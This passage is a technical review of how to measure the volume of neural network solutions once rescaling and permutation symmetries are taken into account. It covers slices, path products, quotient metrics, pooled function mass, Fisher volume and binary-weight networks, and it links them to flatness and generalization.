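The weight vectors that map to any patch of the rescaling quotient form an infinitely long tube, so there is no number of copies to divide by. One can try dividing by the length of the orbit instead, measured so that all parts of the orbit count equally. Every group has a natural measure of this kind, called Haar measure, under which a set of symmetries keeps its size when you multiply them all by a fixed symmetry. For positive scale factors, Haar measure is length on a logarithmic scale, so the factors from 1 to 10 count as much as those from 10 to 100.

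In the one-neuron example, we can measure the patch of slopes between u − δ and u + δ by keeping, on each slope's hyperbola, a stretch over which w grows by a factor of e. In the coordinates u and t from the previous section, $dw\,dv = du\,dt$ and each stretch has length 1 in t, so the stretches cover a total area of 2δ wherever they begin. The patch therefore has size 2δ in the quotient for both u = 1 and u = 2, and the ratio of the two sizes is 1. A different unit of orbit length would not change the ratio, because it would multiply both sizes by the same constant. Restricting w to between 1/R and R also gave a ratio of exactly 1 earlier, because it keeps an orbit length of 2 ln R for every slope.

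The construction works because rescaling one incoming and one outgoing weight preserves area. Whenever rescaling preserves raw volume, dividing by Haar measure gives the quotient a volume that is unique up to a constant factor. In the networks of Dinh and colleagues' theorem, rescaling preserves volume only when $n_1 = n_2$. For a single neuron, it does so only when there are as many incoming as outgoing weights, which is the case in the middle of a constant-width network without biases. A bias adds one incoming weight, so rescaling no longer preserves volume.

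Attention's query-key symmetry also preserves raw volume. According to *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, the symmetry group of an attention layer acts freely and properly on typical weight vectors, so the symmetry meets both requirements. If the query and key matrices are square, the resulting volume is ordinary volume in the entries of the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, just as it was ordinary length in u for one neuron.

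In practice $d_h$ is smaller than $d$, so the possible products form a curved surface of matrices of rank $d_h$. The ordinary area on this surface differs from the measure that the Haar construction gives. Doubling the query matrix doubles the product and multiplies raw volume by $2^{d d_h}$. The surface has dimension $2dd_h - d_h^2$, so doubling every matrix on it multiplies area by $2^{2dd_h - d_h^2}$. Relative to area, the Haar construction therefore gives a product matrix more weight than its double by a factor of $2^{d_h(d - d_h)}$, or about $10^{8{,}600}$ for $d = 512$ and $d_h = 64$. The construction is unique only in the sense that raw volume determines the result, which doesn't show that raw volume was the right starting point.

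If rescaling changes raw volume, the volume of a stretch of an orbit depends on where the stretch begins. Take a neuron with ten incoming weights w and one outgoing weight v. Near a given u = vw, a stretch of fixed orbit length has a volume proportional to $1/v^9$, so doubling v at the start of the stretch makes the volume 512 times smaller. One therefore has to specify where on each orbit to measure. Grouped-query attention has the same problem.

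### Slices

A slice contains one weight vector from each orbit. The volume of a region is then the ordinary volume of the part of the slice inside that region. In the one-neuron example, the slice is a curve, so this volume is a length.

On the slice w = 1, the outgoing weight v equals u, and each band covers a length of 2δ. On the balanced slice w = v, the point for slope u is $(\sqrt{u}, \sqrt{u})$ and the band covers a length of about $2\delta/\sqrt{2u}$, so the length for u = 1 is 1.41 times the length for u = 2. The bands' widths where they come closest to the origin have the same ratio. The Haar construction gives a ratio of 1 because the same orbit length covers a longer stretch of the hyperbola for u = 2, which exactly offsets the narrower band.

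With ten inputs, the slices give results that differ far more. The table compares a vector u of length 1 with one of length 2, for small δ.

| Measure on the quotient | Ratio with one input | Ratio with ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw volume divided by Haar measure | 1 | undefined |
| Slice with v = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slice with incoming weights of length 1 | 1 | 512 |
| Slice with incoming weights of length v | 1.41 | 32 |

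Two of these slices correspond to Gaussian priors. For ten inputs, a very broad Gaussian also gives a ratio of 512, and a tight Gaussian gives 32 once the penalty on the norm is removed. Someone who believes in a Gaussian prior therefore has a reason to prefer one slice to another, but the symmetry alone doesn't provide one.

For a neuron with 784 inputs and ten outputs, the choice between fixing the incoming weights at length 1 and fixing the outgoing weights at length 1 matters even more. If the product of the two lengths is twice as large in one solution as in another, switching slices changes the ratio of their volumes by a factor of $2^{774}$, or about $10^{233}$. Rescaling the neuron by a factor of two changed the volume visible along straight lines by the same amount. Fixing a slice removes the dependence on which equivalent weights training found, but introduces an equally large dependence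 on the choice of slice.

Researchers use both slices. Dong and Cheng suggest incoming weights of length 1 as a convenient choice for calculations. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Miyagawa, 2026) uses balanced neurons and describes each by its direction and the product of its two lengths. In deeper networks, the least-norm point that Laurent and colleagues proved unique is balanced at every neuron.

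### Path products

An alternative to choosing representatives is to use coordinates that rescaling doesn't change. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Yi, Meng and colleagues, 2019) uses products of weights along paths through the network. A path runs from an input to an output through one neuron per hidden layer. Rescaling a neuron on the path multiplies one weight in the product and divides another by the same factor, so the product stays the same. In the one-neuron example, the only path product is vw = u.

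There are usually far more paths than weights, and their products aren't independent. Take one hidden neuron with incoming weights $w_1, w_2$ and outgoing weights $w_3, w_4$. The four products are

$$p_1 = w_1w_3, \quad p_2 = w_1w_4, \quad p_3 = w_2w_3, \quad p_4 = w_2w_4 = \frac{p_2p_3}{p_1}.$$

Three of the path products determine the fourth. In general, a network with N weights and H hidden neurons needs the products along N − H paths, called basis paths, and N − H is also the dimension of the quotient. To find basis paths in a network of constant width, Yi and colleagues mark the diagonal weights of each layer and take the paths that leave the diagonal at most once. They define flatness as before, but perturb the basis-path products instead of the weights.

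The resulting measures don't change under rescaling, but they depend on which paths form the basis. In the small example, replacing $p_1$ by $p_4$ as a coordinate divides volumes by $p_1/p_4$. This factor is 1 if all four weights are equal and 100 if $w_1 = w_3 = 10$ and $w_2 = w_4 = 1$. The choice of basis can therefore change the ratio between these two solutions' volumes by a factor of 100, and the function gives no reason to prefer either basis.

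Yi and colleagues derived a generalization bound that gets worse as the ratio of the largest to the smallest basis-path product grows. Networks with balanced products count as flatter, but a single product near zero makes the bound useless, and trained networks have many small weights. They compared two 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one trained on batches of 128 images, which reached 87.78 per cent test accuracy, and one trained on batches of 2,048, which reached 86.3 per cent. Plots of the loss along two random directions in path coordinates showed a flatter surface around the small-batch network. With only two networks and two directions, the experiment illustrates the definition of flatness more than it supports a link to generalization.

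### A sphere for every neuron

Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, used the unit-norm slice to compare trained networks. Working layer by layer from the first hidden layer, they divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the norm of the incoming weights, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. This moves all the scale into the last layer. They study classification error instead of the loss, and the predicted class depends only on which output is largest, so the overall scale of the last layer doesn't affect the error. They set its norm to the square root of the number of outputs. Each hidden neuron's incoming weight vector then lies on its own unit sphere, and the last layer's weights together lie on another sphere.

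All the weights except biases and batch-normalization parameters now lie on surfaces of finite size, so every region has a finite volume. One could report that volume as a share of the product of spheres, as with normalized networks. Dead neurons and growing last-layer weights no longer cause infinities. But functions that differ only in the scale of their output become the same point, so u = 1 and u = 2 in the one-neuron example can no longer be compared.

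To remove permutations, they match the neurons of one network to those of another, layer by layer from the first. In each layer, an assignment algorithm finds the ordering that maximizes the sum of the dot products between paired neurons, and they reorder the second network's incoming and outgoing weights to match. Except in degenerate cases, this recovers the original order when the two networks differ only by a shuffling of neurons, but it may not find the closest arrangement of two different networks. They then connect the matched networks by a path along which each neuron moves on a great circle of its sphere. The squared distance between the networks is the sum of the neurons' squared distances on their spheres.

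Pittorino and colleagues trained a network with two fully connected hidden layers of 512 neurons, a small convolutional network, and VGG16 with batch normalization. They trained the first two on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 only. For each, they looked for three types of solution. They used ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum to get standard solutions, and replicated SGD, which trains five coupled copies of the network, to get flatter ones. They got solutions that generalize badly by training first on random labels and then on the real labels. All the solutions had training errors below 1 per cent.

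They measured flatness by adding random noise to every weight in proportion to its size and averaging the rise in training error over 100 draws. Replicated SGD gave the flattest solutions and the lowest test errors, while training first on random labels gave the sharpest solutions and the highest test errors. This agrees with the idea that flat solutions generalize better, but the result doesn't depend on the spheres. Rescaling a neuron also rescales the proportional noise, so this measure would have been the same on the original weights.

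Removing symmetries did affect the distances and paths between solutions. After normalization and matching, flatter solutions were consistently closer to each other than sharper ones were, and the error barriers between them were lower. The barriers were lowest between two solutions from replicated SGD and highest between two that had started from random labels, with five pairs tested for each combination. Matching accounted for most of the reduction in barrier height. Normalization mainly changed the distances and the shape of the path, so that the error rose more slowly near the flatter end.

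Some barriers remained, and in VGG16 the training error reached about 20 per cent between solutions found by replicated SGD. When Pittorino and colleagues trained the midpoint of a path for 300 epochs and connected it to both ends, the barriers in VGG16 fell below 0.1 per cent for every combination of solutions. In most of the other networks, these one-bend paths had no barrier once they had matched the neurons.

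From this, Pittorino and colleagues propose that flat solutions lie at the centre of a large connected structure, with sharper ones branching out from it. The distances are consistent with this, but they depend on how the representatives are chosen. The normalization scales every neuron's incoming weights to unit norm, even if the neuron has almost no effect on the output, so two networks that differ only in the incoming weights of such a neuron can appear far apart. Pittorino and colleagues describe their normalization as one reasonable choice among several.

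They repeated the study with networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. These networks have no rescaling symmetry, only permutations and sign flips, and any set of their weight vectors is finite, so its volume is the number of vectors in it. Flatter solutions again generalized better and had lower barriers between them. Since this pattern appeared without any choice of slice, it is some evidence that the slice didn't produce it. Matching barely changed the barriers in networks with one hidden layer of 101 neurons on synthetic data, but it lowered them in deeper networks.

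### Metrics that respect the symmetry

A slice breaks the symmetry by explicitly choosing one point on each orbit. One can instead choose a metric under which a small weight change and its rescaled version are equally long. This metric splits each small change into a part along the orbit, which has no effect on the function, and a part perpendicular to the orbit. The perpendicular part has the same length at every point of the orbit, so it defines a length in the quotient, and lengths define volumes.

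Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (*Hide & Seek*, 2025) developed this approach for transformers, where earlier studies had found little correlation between flatness and generalization. They suspected those studies had corrected only for rescaling, while attention has a much larger symmetry. In an attention layer with d × d matrices, the 4d² weights produce a set of distinct functions with only 2d² dimensions, so half the directions in weight space are redundant.

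Their measure, geodesic sharpness, is the largest rise in the loss over all points at a given distance in the quotient. They reach these points along geodesics, the straightest possible curves under the chosen metric, which start out perpendicular to the orbit. For the one-neuron example, one compatible metric divides each weight's change by the weight:

$$\text{length}^2 = \frac{dw^2}{w^2} + \frac{dv^2}{v^2}.$$

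Its geodesics multiply both weights by a steadily growing factor, so after a distance $r$ the slope is $u\,e^{\sqrt{2}\,r}$ and the loss is $m u^2 (e^{\sqrt{2}\,r} - 1)^2$. At $r = 0.5$ the loss is $1.06\,m u^2$, compared with $0.69\,m u^2$ along a straight line with the same starting direction and speed. Straight lines correspond to the older adaptive sharpness measures. Da Silva and colleagues report that including the curvature of the path was crucial to finding a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization in real transformers, on both text and images.

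The metric used to define this sharpness also defines a volume. A small change in slope from u to u + du has length $du/(\sqrt{2}\,u)$, so the band for u = 1 is twice as large as the band for u = 2. Multiplying the squared length by u² changes this ratio to 1, and the new metric is equally compatible with the symmetry because u is constant on each orbit. Other functions of u can produce any ratio. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that compatibility doesn't single out one metric. They compare the choice to preconditioning, the rescaling of directions that many optimizers use to speed up training. That is a fair description for optimization, where a preconditioner only has to work well, but comparing volumes requires a reason why one metric is right.

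The network's outputs might supply a metric. Dong and Cheng define the squared length of a small weight change as the average squared change it causes in the outputs on the training examples. In the full weight space, such a metric made every area zero because steps along an orbit have zero length, but the quotient no longer contains those steps. In the one-neuron example, a change in slope of du has length $\sqrt{m}\,du$, and the ratio is 1.

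With this metric, however, volume can't distinguish between solutions that fit perfectly, because the metric already accounts for flatness. Near such a solution, the mean squared error is, to leading order, the squared distance from that solution. The low-loss region in the quotient is then approximately a ball of radius √ε around each solution, and these balls all have nearly the same volume for small ε.

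The metric also requires at least as many training examples as the quotient has dimensions. For a network with d inputs, h hidden neurons, one output and no biases, the quotient has hd dimensions, and with n examples the metric can assign nonzero length to at most n independent directions. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons therefore requires at least 78,400 examples, more than the 60,000 in the MNIST training set of handwritten digits. With fewer, some changes to the function have length zero, so the volume is again zero.

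Dong and Cheng work out one case completely. If neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, the function is $\sum_i a_i (w_i^{\top}x)^2$, which depends only on the symmetric matrix $Q = \sum_i a_i w_i w_i^{\top}$. For ten inputs, $Q$ has 55 independent entries, no matter how many neurons there are. Permutation and rescaling don't account for all the weight vectors that give the same $Q$. If two neurons have equal outgoing weights, for example, rotating their incoming weights into each other also leaves $Q$ unchanged, so dividing out only a chosen list of symmetries doesn't guarantee one point per function.

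### Flatness on the quotient

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* goes furthest in building a theory on the quotient. It takes the smooth part of the quotient, assumes some fixed metric on it, and defines quotient flatness F as the sum of the loss's curvatures measured with that metric. A small F means a flat solution. The loss is half the mean squared error. If the network fits all n training examples exactly, F has a simple form:

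$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|g_i\|^2,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the network's output on example i, taken in the quotient.

F depends on the metric, which is an input to the theory. In the one-neuron example, ordinary length in u gives F = m for every slope. Length on the balanced slice gives F = 2mu, so u = 2 is twice as sharp as u = 1. The relative lengths in the formula above give F = 2mu², so u = 2 is four times as sharp as u = 1.

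The central result is that if stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η and batch size B is stable at a solution, then

$$F \le \frac{2B}{\eta}.$$

A solution is stable if a step taken near it doesn't increase the expected squared distance from it. A step multiplies the displacement by I − ηA, where A averages $g_i g_i^{\top}$ over the batch. Summing the stability condition over all directions gives $\eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2) \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(A)$. The right side equals 2F and the left side is at least ηF²/B, so F ≤ 2B/η. With η = 0.1 and batches of 128, stable solutions have F ≤ 2,560. Small batches and large learning rates therefore rule out sharp solutions, whatever the metric.

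But the gradient descent in this theorem takes place on the quotient and follows the chosen metric, while ordinary training takes place in weight space. In the one-neuron example, a small ordinary step changes the slope u by $-\eta\,(w^2 + v^2)$ times the derivative of the loss with respect to u. This change is about fifty times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), although both points represent the same function, so the quotient alone doesn't determine the step. Miyagawa deals with this by assuming that the average step and its noise depend only on the quotient point. For a ReLU neuron, this assumption is plausible if the weights start balanced, because small gradient steps on the loss preserve the balance, but it fails if they start unbalanced.

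*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* then connects F to generalization. A flat solution can't react too strongly to small changes in a training input: the average squared slope of the function at the training inputs is at most KF, where K depends on the size of the first layer, the smallest input and the metric. Doubling all lengths divides F by four and multiplies K by four, so the product is unaffected even though F alone is not. If the test inputs are spread evenly over small balls of radius r around the training inputs, and the network is linear within each ball, the mean squared test error is at most

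$$2r^2\,(KF + \ell^2),$$

where ℓ limits how steep the true function is.

The experiments are small. In the first, a ReLU network with four inputs and ten hidden neurons learned 25 examples generated by another network, using 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size. Eleven combinations met the stability condition, and all eleven satisfied the bound, as the theorem requires. In the second, 28 of 32 training runs, with widths from 6 to 40, fitted the data, and all 28 had test errors below the predicted limit. The test inputs came from balls of radius 0.15 around the training inputs, so the assumption about the data held by construction. Real images in thousands of dimensions are rarely that close to a training example, and the bound is of little use for inputs further away. The paper lists deep networks, cross-entropy and the non-smooth parts of the permutation quotient as open problems.

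## Measuring volume over functions instead of weights

Dividing out the symmetries requires a measure on the quotient space, and rescaling usually doesn't provide one. We can avoid the quotient by keeping the full weight space with its prior and measuring the probability that a weight vector drawn from the prior computes a given function. This removes the problem of counting symmetric copies, but the probability still depends on the prior.

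### The pooled mass of a function

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the map that sends each weight vector θ to the function $f_\theta$ it computes. The pooled mass of a function f is the total prior mass of all the weight vectors that this map sends to f:

$$P(f) = \int_{\{\theta \,:\, f_\theta = f\}} \rho(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

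The integral includes every permuted and rescaled copy and counts each weight vector once. This removes the need to match neurons, choose a slice or know all the symmetries. If a solution has two identical neurons, and so fewer distinct copies, the integral covers fewer points. If a function needs fewer neurons than the network has, the integral covers all the families of weight vectors that compute it. It also makes no difference whether low-loss paths join the copies into one region.

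In the one-neuron example, only positive w and v produce a positive slope, so the band around a hyperbola already contains every weight vector with a slope near u. The pooled mass therefore equals the prior mass from the earlier Bessel-function formula, and the mass ratios between slopes are unchanged. For s = 0.5, for example, the ratio is still 76.

### Why exact functions have no mass

The probability of drawing a slope of exactly 1 is zero, as it is for any exact value of a continuous quantity. Most functions with continuous outputs therefore have P(f) = 0, and their ratios are undefined. (Dead neurons are an exception. If all inputs are positive and the Gaussian prior covers the whole plane, the neuron outputs zero whenever w is negative, so the zero function has a mass of one half.)

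One remedy is to count every weight vector whose network's outputs come within some tolerance of f. The band of half-width δ does this for one neuron. Scherlis and Belrose also set a tolerance on outputs, but they measure one neighbourhood instead of pooling all of them. In the one-neuron example, the ratio of the two functions' masses hardly depends on δ when δ is small. The ratio can depend heavily on the tolerance when one function needs fewer neurons than the other, because the two masses then shrink at different rates as the tolerance is reduced.

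The other remedy is to choose a finite set of inputs and record only the class the network predicts for each. With two classes and n inputs, there are at most $2^n$ functions in this sense, and no tolerance is needed. Each of them groups together many of the network's original functions. For example, if the class is the sign of the output, u = 1 and u = 2 give the same class for every positive input, so all positive slopes become one function with a mass of one quarter.

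Recording only the predicted classes can also remove the dependence on the prior's scale. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive constant multiplies the outputs by the same constant without changing their signs, so the standard deviation of each layer's Gaussian has no effect on P(f). With biases, the standard deviations can affect P(f). For example, in a network with two hidden layers, making every standard deviation ten times as large multiplies the weighted inputs to the second hidden layer by 100 but its biases only by 10, so the biases matter less.

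### Estimating pooled mass by sampling

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network small enough to test on every possible input. It has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions, almost all of which the network can compute. They drew $10^{10}$ random weight vectors and counted how often each function appeared.

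If all the functions had equal mass, the same one would almost certainly never appear twice. Instead, the r-th most frequent function had a frequency close to

$$\frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

By this formula, the most frequent function has a mass of about one per cent, and the masses of all the functions span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, since $10^{10}$ samples can include only about the hundred million most frequent functions. The high-mass functions were all simple, in that a standard compression method considerably shortens their list of 128 outputs.

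Valle Pérez and colleagues tried Gaussian and uniform priors of several widths, and the curve of frequency against rank barely changed. This is good evidence that the mass is very uneven under each of these priors, but it doesn't show that the same functions rank highest under each. In a separate experiment on the same kind of network, they compared each function's estimated mass with how often a variant of gradient descent found it. The two agreed closely when the prior's standard deviations were 10 and much less well when they were 1, so the scale of the prior did affect the estimated mass of individual functions.

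In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the same comparison for larger networks. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which leaves $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, functions that fit the training data. They trained the network from a million random starts, stopping each run when it first classified every training image correctly, and counted the functions it found.

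For the other side of the comparison, they used a Gaussian process, because randomly sampled weights would almost never fit 10,000 images. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over outputs that a random network approaches as its layers get wider. They conditioned it on the training labels and then drew a million functions from it. The Gaussian process has no weights, so there are no weight-space copies of the same function to count.

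The two methods found 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.7 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the Gaussian-process samples. The two estimates of a function's probability typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for the trained networks and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. By comparison, only about one in $10^{25}$ of the possible functions makes three or fewer mistakes on the 100 images.

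This is strong evidence that pooled mass, more than gradient descent, explains why these networks generalize, but the match on 913 functions is less impressive than it looks. Mingard and colleagues also found that mistakes on different test images were nearly independent, so the error rates on the 100 individual images roughly predict the probability of every function. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same images will therefore agree on hundreds of functions. Pakman and colleagues also object that the result may not carry over to ordinary networks, because the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide ones. More recently, *Almost Bayesian*, by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, derived the long-run distribution of gradient descent as a tempered Bayesian posterior that also accounts for how accessible each solution is.

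Pooled mass is a property of the function, so rescaling the weights can't change it. Zhang and colleagues used this to test whether flatness or volume better predicts generalization. On image classification, log P(f) still tracked test error when networks were trained with Adam or Entropy-SGD, while flatness tracked it less well. Among the 1,000 functions that training found most often in the network with seven binary inputs, those with more mass tended to be flatter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that volume is the better predictor and that flatness is an imperfect local measure of it.

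### Volume from the Fisher information

Another approach keeps the weight space but measures each step by how far it moves the outputs. This is what the Fisher information matrix F does. For a network with real-valued outputs and Gaussian noise of variance 1, *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the relation

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_{\theta + d\theta}(x) - f_\theta(x)\|^2 = d\theta^{\top} F\, d\theta,$$

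where the average is over inputs x. The corresponding volume of a region R is

$$\int_R \sqrt{\det F(\theta)}\; d\theta.$$

If a change of coordinates stretches the region, F shrinks by enough to keep the volume the same. Sharp and flat copies of the same solution would then have equal volumes.

But for one ReLU neuron,

$$F = m \begin{pmatrix} v^2 & vw \\ vw & w^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det F = m^2(v^2w^2 - v^2w^2) = 0.$$

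The same happens with any continuous symmetry, because steps along an orbit have zero length. Every region then has zero Fisher volume, so ratios of Fisher volumes are as meaningless as ratios of the infinite raw volumes. Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, conclude that one has to choose a lower-dimensional surface on which F is not degenerate before integrating.

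In the one-neuron example, such a surface is a curve that crosses each hyperbola once. Fisher length along any such curve equals length under the output-based quotient metric of Dong and Cheng, so the ratio is 1 for every slice. If we drop the zero eigenvalue but still integrate over both weights, the other eigenvalue, $m(w^2 + v^2)$, grows along the arms of the hyperbola, and the volume is infinite again.

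Removing the directions that don't change the function also removes the advantage of functions that many weight settings produce. For the linear neuron with ten inputs, the zero function loses its advantage of about $4 \times 10^{18}$ in raw volume. Fisher volume therefore can't support the argument that training finds simple functions because they fill more of weight space.

The number of non-zero eigenvalues can also differ between solutions, for instance if one of them has a silent neuron, and then the two volumes have different dimensions. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) uses this degeneracy to measure how much a direction contributes to the learning coefficient λ. If the KL divergence between the correct predictions and the network's grows as $t^{2k}$ with the distance t from a solution in some direction, the squared Fisher length of a unit step in that direction shrinks as $t^{2(k-1)}$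 near the solution. This rate gives k, and the direction contributes 1/(2k) to λ. For duplicate neurons that move apart with cancelling first-order effects, k is 2 and the contribution is 1/4, as before.

Sun and Nielsen's other repair keeps all the dimensions. It replaces F with $F + \varepsilon_1 I$, where $\varepsilon_1$ is a small constant, so that no direction has zero length. Volumes along the orbits are then infinite, so Sun and Nielsen multiply by a Gaussian, which brings back a prior with a scale s. For one neuron with s = 1 and a very small $\varepsilon_1$, the band for u = 1 has 2.8 times the mass of the band for u = 2, compared with 3.7 times under the Gaussian alone. The Fisher factor roughly cancels the difference in the bands' widths, but the Gaussian's penalty on large weights remains.

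### Why there is no uniform measure over functions

If priors on weights are arbitrary, one might prefer to treat all functions equally, but no useful measure does this on the space of all functions on an interval. Equal treatment would mean that shifting a set of functions doesn't change its measure. Ordinary volume has this property in finite-dimensional spaces, but this space of functions has infinitely many dimensions.

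To see why, suppose we measure the distance between two functions by their root-mean-square difference. The functions sin πx, sin 2πx, sin 3πx and so on are all equally far from zero and from each other. If we scale them to a distance of 1/2 from zero, they are about 0.71 apart, so balls of radius 1/4 around them don't overlap. These balls all fit inside the ball of radius 1 around zero. If moving a ball doesn't change its volume, the infinitely many small balls have equal volume, so either the large ball has infinite volume or the small ones have zero volume. Dinh and colleagues' theorem uses the same argument in weight space.

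David Wolpert proposed making function space finite-dimensional by recording the outputs at finitely many inputs. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) extended this to a continuous distribution of inputs and showed that the choice of distribution determines the geometry of function space. Consider the functions max(x − b, 0), which have a single bend at b. Moving the bend by db changes the output by db at every input above b, so the length of the step is $\sqrt{P(x > b)}\;db$. If inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, a short range of bends near 0.25 is 1.7 times as long as an equal range near 0.75. If small inputs are more common, with density 2(1 − x), the ratio is 3. This example has no symmetries, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of inputs.

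Class labels on a finite set of inputs have an obvious uniform measure, which counts every labelling equally. But this measure makes learning impossible, because exactly half of the labellings that fit the training images assign the wrong class to any given new image. A typical function that fits the training images would therefore be wrong about half the time on new images. The networks in Mingard and colleagues' experiment generalized because their prior over functions was extremely uneven.

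### Counting networks with binary weights

Weight space itself has a natural uniform measure if each weight can take only finitely many values. Pakman and colleagues studied networks whose N weights are all 1 or −1, with N between about 76,000 and 152,000. Their prior gives each of the $2^N$ possible weight vectors the same probability. Like Pittorino and colleagues' binary networks, these networks have no rescaling symmetry and no infinite volumes.

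The weights still have permutation symmetry. In the smallest network, the 64 neurons in one layer and the 6 filters in another can be ordered in about $10^{92}$ ways. Reordering them changes neither the training accuracy nor the test accuracy, and the count covers the whole weight space, including every reordered copy of every solution, so permutation symmetry can't bias the result.

Pakman and colleagues estimated how many weight vectors have each combination of training and test accuracy. They take a random walk through weight space, flipping a few weights at a time, and make moves towards common combinations less likely until the walk visits all combinations equally often. The correction this requires shows how common each combination is. For the smallest network on handwritten digits, the table compares the most common test accuracy among weight vectors that fit the training data perfectly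 with the average test accuracy that gradient descent reached.

| Training images | Most common accuracy (%) | Gradient descent (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |

Across three networks and two datasets, the difference was 21 to 30 points with 30 images and 5 to 14 points with 600. But for the deeper network on handwritten digits, the difference fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rose to 12.6.

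Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10 per cent accuracy, so volume alone accounts for a good part of generalization here, and for more of it as the data increase. Gradient descent still improves accuracy at every size tested. It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary networks, because restricting weights to 1 and −1 is a strong choice of prior. The restriction gives all the neurons in a layer incoming weight vectors of the same length, much as a slice does. It also rules out weights of zero, so a neuron can't be disconnected by having all its outgoing weights equal zero. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that binary networks differ from typical ones.

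### Wide and deep products of matrices

Alexander and colleagues proved results about pooled mass for continuous weights, in a model where the weights are matrices and the function is their product. In the linear case, the network computes

$$W = W_d\,W_{d-1} \cdots W_1,$$

and the task is to recover an unknown matrix of low rank from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. They analysed Guess and Check, which draws weights from the prior until the training loss falls below a threshold. This is equivalent to drawing from the prior restricted to weights that fit, so its success rate is the fraction of the pooled mass that generalizes.

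The theorem about width covers linear networks and networks with odd activations such as tanh. The prior draws each weight independently from a distribution symmetric about zero, with a standard deviation that shrinks as the layers get wider. As the width grows, the probability that a solution generalizes approaches the probability for weights drawn without regard to the data. This happens because the entries of the matrix that a very wide network produces behave like independent Gaussian variables, so the measurements fix some combinations of entries and carry no information about the others.

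The inputs explain the apparent contradiction with Mingard and colleagues, whose very wide networks generalized well. Each column of W can be treated as the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs are perpendicular, and a wide random network with an odd activation gives independent outputs for perpendicular inputs. Images of digits overlap heavily, so learning about one image gives information about the network's output on others.

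The theorem about depth has the opposite result, under stronger assumptions. It assumes that the network is linear, the unknown matrix has rank one and norm one, and the measurements approximately preserve the size of low-rank matrices. The prior is Gaussian, but Alexander and colleagues rescale each draw so that the product W also has norm one. As the depth d grows, the probability that a solution fails to generalize falls at least as fast as a constant divided by d. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than any other, so most of the prior mass lies near rank-one matrices, like the unknown one.

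The two theorems assume different priors, since only the second fixes the norm of the product, but this probably doesn't explain why they disagree. In the linear case, fixing the norm of a very wide product would give a uniform prior over all matrices of norm one, most of which are far from rank one.

Symmetry doesn't distort either result. The invertible-matrix symmetry of linear networks makes the orbits unbounded, but both priors have finite mass. The theorems depend only on the distribution of the product W, which already accounts for all the weight vectors that produce each value of W.

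The scale of the prior still matters. In the earlier linear network with one input and M hidden neurons, slope 1 had a higher prior density than slope 2, but with the weights' standard deviation fixed at 1, this advantage almost disappeared as M grew. If the outgoing weights instead have variance 1/M, as in the theorem about width, the slope's distribution approaches a standard Gaussian as M grows, and the ratio of the two densities rises to 4.5.

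The theorem about width keeps the training threshold fixed as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether, at any given width, a small enough threshold would make most of the remaining mass generalize.

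## What symmetry does to description lengths, PAC-Bayes bounds and Bayesian evidence

Arguments that link volume to generalization usually rely on description length, a PAC-Bayes bound on the error on new data, or the Bayesian evidence for a model. Each has a form that gives the same answer for all equivalent weight vectors, but that form is hard to compute. The usual substitutes start from the one weight vector that training found, so rescaling and permutation can change the result even though the network's function stays the same.

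### One divergence behind all three

The KL divergence, which Scherlis and Belrose used to compare two networks' predictions, can also compare two distributions over weights. Let P be the prior and Q a distribution over weight vectors that fit the data. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\left[\ln \frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)}\right].$$

If Q is the prior restricted to a region A with prior mass P(A), the ratio is 1/P(A) everywhere in A, so the divergence is −ln P(A). Scherlis and Belrose instead make Q uniform over A. With a Gaussian prior of equal variances, the divergence depends only on A's raw volume and the mean squared distance of its points from the origin, and is at least −ln P(A).

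For description length, Hinton and van Camp argue that sending a network drawn from Q takes a net KL(Q‖P)/ln 2 bits, plus the bits needed to correct the network's errors on the data.

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average test error of networks drawn from Q. Fix P and a number β > 0 before seeing any data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of M training examples, every Q satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \frac{\beta}{8M} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\beta}.$$

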